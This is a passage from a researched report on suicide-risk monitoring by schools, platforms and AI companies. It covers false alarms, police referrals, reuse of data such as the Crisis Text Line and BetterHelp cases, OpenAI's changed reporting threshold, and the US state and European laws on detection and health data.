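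Meta now plans to extend these referrals to conversations with its AI chatbot. Meta says more than 75 clinicians have reviewed how the chatbot replies to teenagers' prompts about suicide and self-harm, but that review can't show how often a referral would be justified. The case for scanning chats is stronger than for posts, because a friend may see a post and call the person who wrote it, whereas nobody else sees a chat. For the same reason, people may write things in a chat that they would never post.

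### Monitoring software in American schools

Some schools buy software that scans what students type on school laptops and accounts. If it finds something worrying, the school gets an alert with the student's name and the text. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such software. Twelve reported monitoring students around the clock, but only six reported having people review the alerts.

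Gaggle, one of the largest companies, serves 5.8 million students, according to *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026). The school district in Vancouver, Washington, agreed to pay it $328,036 for three years, about the cost of one extra counsellor. In one year, Gaggle's alerts there concerned nearly 2,200 students, a tenth of the district's enrolment, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025).

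The best figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's data through a public records request. In ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that homework caused over 200 of the false alarms. The figures cover violence and nudity as well as suicide, so they don't show what share of suicide alerts were false alarms. But Gaggle's staff are supposed to check each problem before alerting a school, so a false alarm rate of almost two-thirds is hard to excuse.

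Some of these alerts revealed students' sexuality or gender identity. Bryan and Lurye found documents that may have outed at least six students to staff in Vancouver. In Durham, North Carolina, most staff found Gaggle helpful, but an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. In 2023, the board voted to stop using Gaggle. That year, Gaggle announced that it would no longer flag words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

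In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, 18% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew. Among LGBTQ+ students, 55% had got into trouble over flagged activity or knew someone who had, compared with 41% of other students, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. These percentages overstate how often students are outed or get into trouble, because a whole class may know about the same incident. The gap between 55% and 41% is more informative, though LGBTQ+ students may also be more likely to hear about these incidents.

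Some students respond to monitoring by hiding what they think. A girl in Oklahoma told Bryan and Lurye that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. A counsellor in Vancouver found Gaggle good at catching self-harm but said students find a workaround once they know about it. But in another district, a student who may have been a trafficking victim asked for help by writing messages they knew a staff member would read.

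In 2025, GoGuardian, another of these school software companies, began scanning students' conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini for signs of self-harm. If a teenager confides in ChatGPT on a school laptop, both OpenAI and the school's software may therefore check the same message.

### When the police arrive

In Missouri's Neosho school district, a poem that a 16-year-old girl had written years earlier triggered an alert. A counsellor called the police, who woke the family in the middle of the night. The girl was in no danger but was shaken, and her father complained that the school had sent people with guns instead of a social worker. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) reports the case in its summary of a New York Times investigation.

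The same investigation describes a girl called Madi, who texted a friend at night that she planned to overdose on her anxiety medication. An alert reached the school's head counsellor, who passed it to the police. By the time her mother and a police officer reached Madi, she had taken about 15 pills, and they rushed her to hospital (quoted in NextDraft's *Talking Out of School*). Her family had been asleep, so without the alert, probably no one would have found her in time.

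Madi had described what she was about to do, whereas the poem was years old. A school that called the police only over a current and specific plan would still have sent them to Madi, but not to the girl who wrote the poem. But it would miss students who never write down a plan, so it would need a gentler response for them, such as a phone call to a parent.

A visit can also end with a student in hospital against their will. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in danger, but the figures don't show how many. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember these hospitalisations as traumatic and damaging.

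The danger of a police visit also depends on whom the police are visiting. Critics of Facebook's system accuse the company of ignoring anti-Black racism in American policing, according to *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*. Two equally accurate alerts can therefore expose users to different risks, and reviewers who see only a post can't easily account for this.

The same software often monitors for both self-harm and threats. In Tennessee in 2023, Gaggle flagged an offensive joke about killing Mexicans that a 13-year-old girl had made in a chat with classmates who had been teasing her. The police arrested her that morning, and according to her family, they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee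 law required schools to report threats of mass violence immediately, so once the software had flagged the joke, the staff had little room to treat it as anything but a threat.

### Does school monitoring save lives?

There is good reason to think that scanning sometimes identifies students in real danger. Tracy Clements, a counsellor in Neosho, was sceptical of it until an alert showed that a student had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house and found pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. School officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle, a monitoring program, has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

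Nobody knows how often this happens, or how it compares with the harm. A 2023 study by RAND, a research institute, found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Researchers who worked on the study warned in Time that the software might cause more problems than it solves. O'Daffer and colleagues also report a lack of research on whether the software works.

Some studies count alerts rather than what happened to the students. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) studied 227 young people and linked problems such as cyberbullying to severe alerts about suicide or self-harm. These links may help identify struggling students, but an alert isn't a suicide attempt, and the study can't show that responding to an alert prevents one.

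*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* provides the most favourable evidence. It compared 65 counties that had used GoGuardian's suicide alerts for a sustained period with 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates were similar in the two groups before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the counties with the software. GoGuardian (2025) introduces these results with the words "We analyzed", which suggests the company took part in the study.

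A fall this large would be remarkable if the software caused it, especially since county figures include young people whose schools may not have used it. Districts that buy such software may also hire counsellors or start other programmes at the same time. The study adjusted for demographic and regional differences, but by its own account it can't establish much about cause.

GoGuardian also advertises that its software has prevented an estimated 18,623 students from coming to physical harm. According to a footnote to the same announcement, this is the number of at-risk students about whom it alerted schools. Counting them all as saved assumes that every alert was right, that every student would otherwise have been hurt and that every school's response worked.

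Neosho's record is more impressive. The district averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted the software in 2020, then had none for four years. If the underlying rate had stayed at two a year, the chance of four years without a suicide would be about 1 in 3,000. But districts are most likely to buy such software after an unusually bad period, when deaths would probably have fallen anyway. Neosho had also set up a mental health task force and taught students coping skills, and Clements doesn't give the software full credit.

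### Why Radar closed and the others didn't

The people behind all three systems had good intentions, but only Radar closed. The reasons may lie in who agreed to the monitoring, who received the alerts and what outsiders could learn about the results.

| | Samaritans Radar | Facebook | School software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed? | Subscribers, but not the people they followed | Users may not know about the scanning | Often parents, when they sign for a school laptop |
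| Who gets the alert? | Any follower who signed up | Facebook's reviewers, then sometimes the police | School staff, then sometimes parents or the police |
| What do outsiders know? | Press reports that 4% of alerts were genuine | The number of referrals | A few districts' figures |

Radar's choice of recipients did it the most damage. An email is much milder than a police visit, but Samaritans could send one to someone the writer feared. The charity also publicised Radar to the people it would monitor, who could respond on the same network. Facebook's users have had less to react to. *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* points out that people may not know the software is analysing what they post. Their lack of protest therefore isn't good evidence that they accept the monitoring.

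Students have less choice than either group. They can't easily leave school, and some families can't afford a second computer that would let their child avoid the monitoring. When a father in Oklahoma asked whether his daughter could bring a personal laptop to school, the district refused. In the 2024 survey, 42% of parents wanted to be able to opt their child out of AI used for student safety.

Administrators also find it hard to stop monitoring. Neosho's director of counselling told The New York Times that the district kept the software on even during the summer break, because if they turned it off, "somebody can die". Administrators have a reason to keep the software even if it does more harm than good, since a district that drops it may be blamed for the next suicide, while nobody will blame a district that keeps it for a student who was too scared to look something up.

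Publishing results can improve a system and make it easier to judge. Officials in Lawrence had a record of which alerts were non-issues and adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alarms. Other districts could use the same figures to decide whether to buy the software.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids Radar's worst mistakes, because the user chooses who gets the alert and receives a warning before it is sent. But OpenAI hasn't said how many people use it, and even that number would be much less informative than figures on how many alerts were justified and what happened after them.

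### The people who read the alerts

In Neosho, the director of counselling spent about a quarter of his working hours on alerts, and the other counsellors spent about a third of theirs. One administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts because a class had been researching suicide. In New Franklin, another Missouri district, software from Bark has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022 for about 400 students. That is at least 500 per student, too many for anyone to consider each one carefully. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors.

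Reviewers also have to judge words without knowing what prompted them. Gaggle's reviewers get a screenshot, which may not show whether a violent scene belongs to a short story. One student in Lawrence said she was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". In New Franklin, a consultant who knows the students gives priority to those who have triggered alerts before. That can help her notice a pattern, but a false alarm can also make a student's next alert look more serious.

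A counsellor who knows the student will usually judge an alert better than a stranger can, but the student may mind much more that the counsellor has read it. If a teenager writes about homophobic parents, a reviewer in another state invades their privacy, but a teacher who talks to those parents could put the teenager in danger. As a compromise, a stranger could remove the obvious false alarms and pass only the rest to someone at the school. Gaggle already works roughly like this, and the benefit depends on how good the first review is. Gaggle describes its reviewers as trained safety professionals, but students in Lawrence allege in a lawsuit that it outsources the work to contractors, according to the AI Incident Database.

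In Vancouver, the records of alerts meant to protect students put their privacy at risk. When reporters asked the district what kind of content Gaggle had flagged, staff accidentally sent them links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. These included writing about suicide, addiction and eating disorders, as well as role-play with AI chatbots. Anyone with a link could open the file without a password. Gaggle has since started requiring a login, but only after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that school staff who get an alert on their phones late at night can respond quickly.

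## Where does the data go after it is collected?

The school district in Vancouver released its students' writing by mistake. More often, data about people in trouble reaches someone new because somebody decided to reuse it, sometimes for a purpose unrelated to protecting them. Companies, courts and governments have all reused such data, in some cases people's conversations with ChatGPT.

### A gambler's data as a sales tool

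Between 2017 and 2019, a man the English courts call RTM had a gambling problem and lost money on Sky Betting and Gaming's websites. He later asked the company for the data it held on him and learned how closely it had tracked him. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the company kept about 500 data points on each customer and updated them continuously. Its models classified him as "high-value", and the company marketed to him accordingly.

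The company used RTM's records to market to him, though they could have shown that he was at risk. It also had a procedure for cutting off marketing to customers at risk, but never applied it to him. It had set the financial triggers so high that he couldn't have reached them on his modest means, even when he was gambling all the money he could find. Its witnesses accepted that some of the customers its marketing team most wanted might also be the ones most at risk.

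RTM sued, and in January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour. The judge held that RTM hadn't validly consented to the marketing, even though he had ticked the boxes, because his addiction had impaired his ability to choose.

The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 21 April 2026. According to the official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer clearly signalled agreement that was free, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind, so a hidden addiction doesn't invalidate consent. The case has gone back to the High Court, where RTM can still argue that the company used his data unfairly.

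In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, Warby (2026), who wrote the leading judgment, reasoned that no company could comply with a test that depended on customers' private states of mind. A company would never know, for example, if someone had ticked a box with a gun to their head. But he suggested that using a person's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised that person's ability to choose.

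Under a "should have known" standard, a company with 500 data points on a customer will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known about an addiction. If only actual knowledge counted, a company would be legally safer if it never looked for addiction.

The Gambling Commission has banned companies from using its new financial risk assessments commercially, but that ban wouldn't have protected RTM. Warby notes that the company built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions with it, not from credit files. An AI company that monitored for emotional reliance could also be tempted to use its data commercially, because it would have a list of its most attached users, who may also be the least likely to cancel a subscription.

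### Two services that people trusted

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers support people by text message. It trained software on past conversations to move the people at highest risk to the front of the queue, which is a good use of the data. But it also removed names and other identifying details from conversation data and shared it with Loris, a company it had set up to sell customer service software. Language that calms people in crisis might also help customer service agents calm angry customers. The charity owned part of Loris, so it would benefit financially if the company did well.

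Politico revealed on 28 January 2022 that Crisis Text Line was sharing data with Loris. Crisis Text Line at first defended the arrangement, saying that the data was anonymous and that people had agreed to its terms. Three days later it stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had.

Nobody has shown that Loris identified anyone from the data. The objection was that people had written to a charity because they were desperate, and few could have expected to help train a sales tool. The terms were a weak defence, because someone texting a crisis line is in no state to study a privacy policy.

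BetterHelp, an online therapy company, shared data that identified people. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection regulator, accused it of giving Facebook, Snapchat and other companies its customers' email addresses and information from their health questionnaires, after promising to keep their health data private. The regulator said BetterHelp used some customers' history of therapy to have Facebook find similar people and show them its advertisements. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing. About 800,000 customers were eligible for refunds, so the payment came to less than $10 each.

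Even an email address reveals something about a person's health when it appears on a list of people who have sought therapy. A list of everyone who had seen a crisis banner in an AI assistant would be just as sensitive, even without any of their conversations.

### Chats that OpenAI couldn't delete

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases its copy within 30 days. For over four months in 2025, a court order prevented it from doing so for most consumer accounts.

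The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get round newspaper paywalls might delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output even if users had deleted it. One user asked to join the case to object, but Wang refused. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, after the two sides reached an agreement, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

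The publishers also asked to examine a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI proposed 20 million as a compromise, but later offered to hand over only conversations relevant to the publishers' articles. Wang ordered it to provide all 20 million with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order. The court restricted who could see the logs and what they could do with them.

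These protections lower the risk, but conversations are hard to make anonymous. Software can remove a user's name and phone number but leave in other details that could identify them, such as their job, a small town and a sister's overdose. If even one in 10,000 conversations mentioned suicide, the sample of 20 million would contain 2,000 that did.

Both orders arose from a copyright dispute between OpenAI and another party, and had nothing to do with the behavior or safety of the users who had confided in the company. OpenAI opposed both orders and lost, so even a company that intends to delete a conversation as promised may not be able to.

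### When governments ask

Governments also ask OpenAI for information about particular users. They may request content (what a user typed or uploaded and what ChatGPT replied) or non-content data, such as a name, an email address or payment records. In an emergency request, the authorities argue that they need the data to prevent a death or serious injury.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
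|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The 2024 figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the 2025 figures from its report for the same months a year later, and the latest figures from its web page *Trust & transparency*. Content requests rose more than elevenfold in 18 months. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the end of 2024 and about 900 million in 2026, so user growth explains only part of the rise.

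OpenAI still discloses content from very few accounts: 84 in the second half of 2025, or roughly one in ten million weekly users. It complied with 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. These totals exclude US national security requests, which companies may legally report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249. Anthropic publishes its national security figures once a year, after a one-year delay.

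Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy*, American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of conversations, except in an emergency. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or a warning could be dangerous or counterproductive. American authorities can also ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. OpenAI might therefore keep a conversation for another six months after the user deletes it.

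### From banning users to telling the police

The authorities made all these requests, but OpenAI can also contact them on its own initiative, and it lowered its threshold for doing so after a mass shooting in Canada.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were students, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The year before, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her messages to ChatGPT, which included references to gun violence. Employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that they decided against it and banned her account in June 2025.

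She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI for negligence, alleging that the company's reviewers recommended telling the police and that its leadership refused. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, notes that no court has tested these claims. The province also asked OpenAI for the shooter's conversations and didn't get them, but the police said that every company they sent a legal request had complied.

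OpenAI had a policy of reporting an "imminent and credible" risk of serious harm to others. After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it would apply the policy more loosely, so that it could report a user who had not revealed a target, a method and a time. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, said that under the new rules it would have reported the account it banned in 2025. In her letter to the minister, O'Leary also offered to help develop good practice for referrals, including for young people.

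OpenAI has also changed the wording of its public policies. In August 2025, it said it "may" refer an imminent threat to the police. In April 2026, it said it does notify them, and called its criteria "flexible".

The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's minister responsible for AI, asked OpenAI to review a year of flagged messages under the new standard and consider whether to give them to the police. OpenAI wouldn't comment, but Solomon said its chief executive had told him the reassessments were already under way.

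This is an example of secondary use. OpenAI's staff had reviewed those messages under one rule, and in many cases the worst a user could expect was a ban. Months later, the same flags could lead to a police visit under a rule that didn't exist when the user wrote the messages. Nobody had to build new software or collect more data.

### Was OpenAI right to lower the threshold?

There is a strong case for the change. Eight people died, and OpenAI thinks the new rule would have led it to call the police. A ban may keep a violent person off ChatGPT, but it doesn't protect the people they might attack. The additional loss of privacy is limited to a small group, because staff have already read the messages before they consider a referral. Local police may also know things about the person that a reviewer in California doesn't, such as whether there are guns in the house. Solomon said Canadians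 expect AI companies to pass on credible warning signs of violence promptly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026).

The usual objection to paternalism doesn't apply either, because these referrals are meant to protect other people.

Arguments against the change mostly concern people who would never have hurt anyone. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's earlier approach sounded "quite reasonable" and that reporting the conversations seems obviously right only in hindsight. He sees little difference between asking an AI company to report conversations and asking Google to monitor everyone's email. The sociologist Mike Zajko warned that rules made in response to a horrific crime may not prevent the next one, and that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell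 ChatGPT. OpenAI itself had worried that "overenforcement" could distress young people and their families.

British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the attack. That may be true, but no one can know what the police would have found eight months earlier or what they could lawfully have done about it.

Preventing a massacre would justify many mistaken referrals to the police, but outsiders can't tell how many OpenAI makes. OpenAI publishes the number of reports it sends to America's clearinghouse for child exploitation, which was 126,597 in the first half of 2026. The same page doesn't give the number of police referrals over violence, or how many turned out to be justified. A lower threshold for referral seems defensible for threats to kill other people, provided that a trained person reviews each case, but it would be much easier to defend if OpenAI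 published those two numbers.

### Does the same apply to suicide?

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, but this didn't reassure everyone. Critics quoted in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* pointed out that technology companies tend to expand surveillance under public and government pressure. They also feared that armed police would make a mental health crisis worse.

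They were right about the pressure, since the threshold for threats to others fell within about six months. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have extended police referrals to adults who are a danger only to themselves. In its April 2026 policy, OpenAI mentions crisis lines, emergency help that users seek themselves, alerts to parents and the trusted contact feature it was about to introduce, but it commits to notifying the police only about harm to others. The policy doesn't repeat the 2025 statement about self-harm, so adults have to infer that it still holds. Altman had already made an exception for users under 18.

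It can also be hard to tell a danger to oneself from a danger to others. Someone in despair may write about wanting to die and then about making an ex-partner sorry. A reviewer with flexible criteria might reasonably treat that as a threat, and the police could visit a person who only wanted to talk about their own pain. A company's promise about self-harm protects such people less if the company defines threats to others more loosely.

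### Leaks

Conversations also leak by accident. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. A title alone can reveal a diagnosis or a divorce. The bug may also have exposed the first message of some new conversations.

In the summer of 2025, Fast Company found about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about mental health. The users had created a link to share the chat and ticked a box that made it discoverable, but many probably hadn't understood that strangers could find it through a search engine. OpenAI removed the option within days. The company could reasonably say that these users had agreed to it, but the episode is another reason to doubt that ticking a box shows that someone understands what they're agreeing to.

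### What could happen to a flag

No AI company handed over a label such as "possible suicide risk" in any of these cases. But a provider that stores such labels creates a record that others might ask for.

It is unclear how much legal protection a risk label would get. OpenAI requires a warrant for the content of conversations, but for non-content data it accepts a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval. A risk label doesn't clearly fit either category, because the user didn't type it and it isn't a billing detail. If a company or a court treated it as non-content data, the authorities could learn that software had judged someone suicidal more easily than they could read what that person had written.

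Opponents in civil lawsuits might also want these records. In April, OpenAI (2026) published a procedure for lawyers seeking user data for civil cases. The company promises to disclose only what the law permits and to notify users first where it legally can. In a custody dispute, one parent's lawyer might ask for any records of ChatGPT showing the other parent a helpline. Six such records in a month could seriously hurt that parent's case, even if ChatGPT was responding to scenes from a crime novel the parent was writing.

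## What does the law demand, and where does it conflict with itself?

Several American states now require chatbot companies to infer whether a user may be at risk of suicide. Privacy laws, sometimes in the same states, restrict what a company may infer about a person's mental health and how it may use that inference. Companies have to work out for themselves how to obey both sets of laws.

### What three states require

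By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed laws on chatbots, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. Hanson counts nearly a dozen states that require "companion chatbots" to detect suicidal expressions and refer the user to help.

Three state laws describe the duty to detect in different words. California's is *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025). New York's main provision is in *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025). Oregon's law, *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026), takes effect in January 2027.

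| State | Operative words | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California | "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" | Yearly count of referrals, sent to the state from July 2027 |
| New York | "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" | None in this provision |
| Oregon | "evidence-based methods for detecting" messages that amount to "suicidal ideation or intent" | Yearly count of referrals on the company's website |

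California and Oregon don't define "evidence-based". Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York doesn't explain what is "reasonable" or what counts as an "expression" of self-harm. A word list backed by a published study might satisfy California even if it missed most hints. But since nobody has a highly accurate method, every company will have failures that a lawyer can point to.

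All three laws require the company to refer the user to a crisis service, such as the national 988 line. None expressly requires it to tell a relative or the police. In Oregon, if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral, the company must offer "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices, but it can choose the intervention. A classifier and a banner like Anthropic's might therefore be enough in many cases. Companies that send conversations to reviewers or alert relatives mostly go beyond what these laws demand.

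The yearly counts will have the same weakness as Facebook's count of wellness checks, because they can't show how many referrals were warranted.

The laws are also unclear about which assistants they cover. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general assistant that people also confide in probably isn't exempt. Oregon's law covers only systems that are designed to simulate a relationship and that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustain a personal dialogue. An assistant that forgot everything after each session would apparently fall outside it. JCOTS sees no meaningful policy distinction between a companion and a chatbot that people use as one.

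### Parents and three-year records

In September 2026, California passed a stricter law for children, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Its crisis rules take effect in July 2027. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

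The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives companies more choice. If a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. The duty to notify a parent doesn't apply if the notice could put the child in serious danger. If the company does notify a parent, it must tell the child. OpenAI doesn't mention telling the child when it describes its current alerts to parents, so it may have to add this step.

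A company that notifies a parent must also preserve any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm for at least three years, and it can't delete the child's account during that time. If the company only connects the child to a crisis line, it doesn't have to do this unless it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed.

A 15-year-old's conversation with a chatbot during a crisis could therefore stay on file until they are 18. The record might help a family find out what the chatbot told their child, but other people could also demand it in an unrelated court case. The law does forbid companies to sell a child's personal information from the chatbot or use their conversations to target advertising. It also requires the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, except for information the company needs to keep the child safe.

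### Lawsuits

The California and Oregon laws let injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In *Oregon SB 1546 the First Chatbot Law with Real Teeth*, the law firm Baker Botts expects such lawsuits to move companies from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay". Oregon requires the user to have lost money or property or suffered some other injury, so the firm overstates the law when it describes a right for "any user" to sue.

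Lawsuits over deaths probably put more pressure on companies. StateScoop reports that Raine's parents sued OpenAI and that Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbot her son Sewell Setzer had used. Both families allege that the chatbots did nothing to intervene when the teenagers expressed thoughts of self-harm. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports seven more suits against OpenAI, filed in California in November 2025 on behalf of both adults and teenagers.

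States have also sued AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Kentucky's case against Character.AI was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, and that by May some companies were changing their policies to prepare for investigations. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI.

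These eight suits rely on consumer protection law. The states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, and they want courts to order stronger protections for users, penalties and damages (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). If the states win, closer monitoring is one of the more obvious remedies a judge could order.

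Litigation mostly pushes companies to monitor users more. A bereaved family can show a court the conversation in which the company missed the signs. Someone the software wrongly flagged may never find out, and someone who stopped confiding in the assistant has no conversation to show. Litigation also gives companies some reason to monitor less, because a flag is evidence that the company knew of a danger. British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting relies heavily on OpenAI having flagged the account. Without the detection laws, a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to monitor users.

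Regulators are also asking about privacy. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers how OpenAI handles health data and how ChatGPT treats minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The same officials could ask a company to explain why it missed one user's crisis and why it kept a record of another's.

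### When the inference itself is protected

Washington's My Health My Data Act protects both health information a person states and health information a company infers with an algorithm. The company needs consent to collect this information, unless collecting it is necessary to provide a product or service the person asked for. Sharing it with someone else, such as the person's brother, requires separate consent, with a similar exception. Connecticut's privacy law also restricts the use of inferred health data, according to Hanson.

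The hypothetical midnight user asked for help with sleep and a job search. The company might argue that checking for danger is part of providing any decent assistant, but the user could reply that they never asked for the checks.

Washington has also passed a chatbot law that requires protocols for identifying eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. One Washington law therefore requires companies to look for signs of an illness, while another restricts how they can use what they infer. The sensible way to reconcile them is to let a company make the inference and show the helpline, because the chatbot law specifically requires it. That argument is much weaker if the company keeps the inference for a year or uses it to improve its products.

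The demand for "evidence-based" methods creates another conflict, because companies need real conversations from people in crisis to develop and test them. Hanson explains that federal health privacy rules allow clinical data to be anonymized by removing 18 kinds of identifier, but this can also remove context that the software needs. If the context stays, a language model may be able to identify the writer. Vermont's privacy law lets people withdraw their consent to the use of sensitive data. If many people with mental health problems did so, companies would have less data about the people the software is meant to help.

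### One user in Oregon

Suppose that in February 2027 the midnight user lives in Portland and uses an assistant that Oregon's law covers. The user never mentions suicide, but the software infers suicidal intent from the late hours, the lost rent, the skipped dinner and the remark about disappearing. The assistant shows a link to the 988 line, and the company keeps the label "possible suicidal intent" on the account for a year.

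The company meets its duty to refer the user by showing the link, provided it has a proper protocol and publishes it. It is less clear that the law required the company to combine the clues. Hanson reads the word "intent" as requiring companies to analyse inferred signals. But the law refers to "input from the user" that "consists of" suicidal ideation or intent. A court could decide that this covers the remark about disappearing but not a pattern across two months of messages. A company worried about lawsuits will probably choose the broader reading and monitor users more.

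The chatbot law doesn't require the company to keep the label. Its yearly report requires only a running total and can't identify anyone. The company does need some record to know whether a user "continues" to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, but a note that it showed the link last night would be enough, and the note could expire within days.

The company may break the law by keeping the label. Oregon's general privacy law treats derived data as personal data and requires consent before a company processes information that reveals a mental health condition. It also limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes the company has disclosed. The law makes an exception for complying with other laws, which should cover the inference and the link. But the exception seems unlikely to cover a label that the chatbot law does not require and that is still on the account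 11 months later.

Paying damages under the chatbot law doesn't release a company from its obligations under other laws either. If the user lived across the river in Vancouver, Washington, the company would also have to consider that state's stricter rules on health data.

### Europe and the "vital interests" ground

The company would face stricter rules if the same user lived in Britain or the European Union. British and EU law prohibit the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, which is why Facebook kept its suicide detection out of the EU. They also require data minimisation, which means a company may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose.

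The most obvious exception is for protecting someone's "vital interests", which essentially means their life. Ordinary personal data can be used if necessary for this purpose. For health data, the person must also be physically or legally incapable of giving consent. The standard example is an unconscious patient whose medical history a hospital needs.

A user who is typing messages can usually give or refuse consent. The exception could cover calling an ambulance for someone who has taken pills and stopped replying. A company might also argue that someone in an acute crisis can't make a real decision, but that would be harder to show from a chat. The exception can't justify scanning millions of people who are in no danger and could have been asked when they signed up.

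Explicit consent is a safer basis for most monitoring. It must be specific and freely given, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. Users must also be able to withdraw it.

European and British law also restrict decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect a person, especially if they use health data. A helpline banner is unlikely to count as a serious effect, but a call to the police probably would. A company can usually avoid the restriction by having an employee make the decision, so a rule meant to protect users can lead to more strangers reading their conversations.

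### Britain's safeguarding ground

Britain now lets organisations use personal data on a ground that EU law doesn't have. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists certain "recognised legitimate interests", including safeguarding vulnerable people. An organisation that relies on this interest must still show that it needs to use the data, but no longer has to weigh its purpose against the person's privacy.

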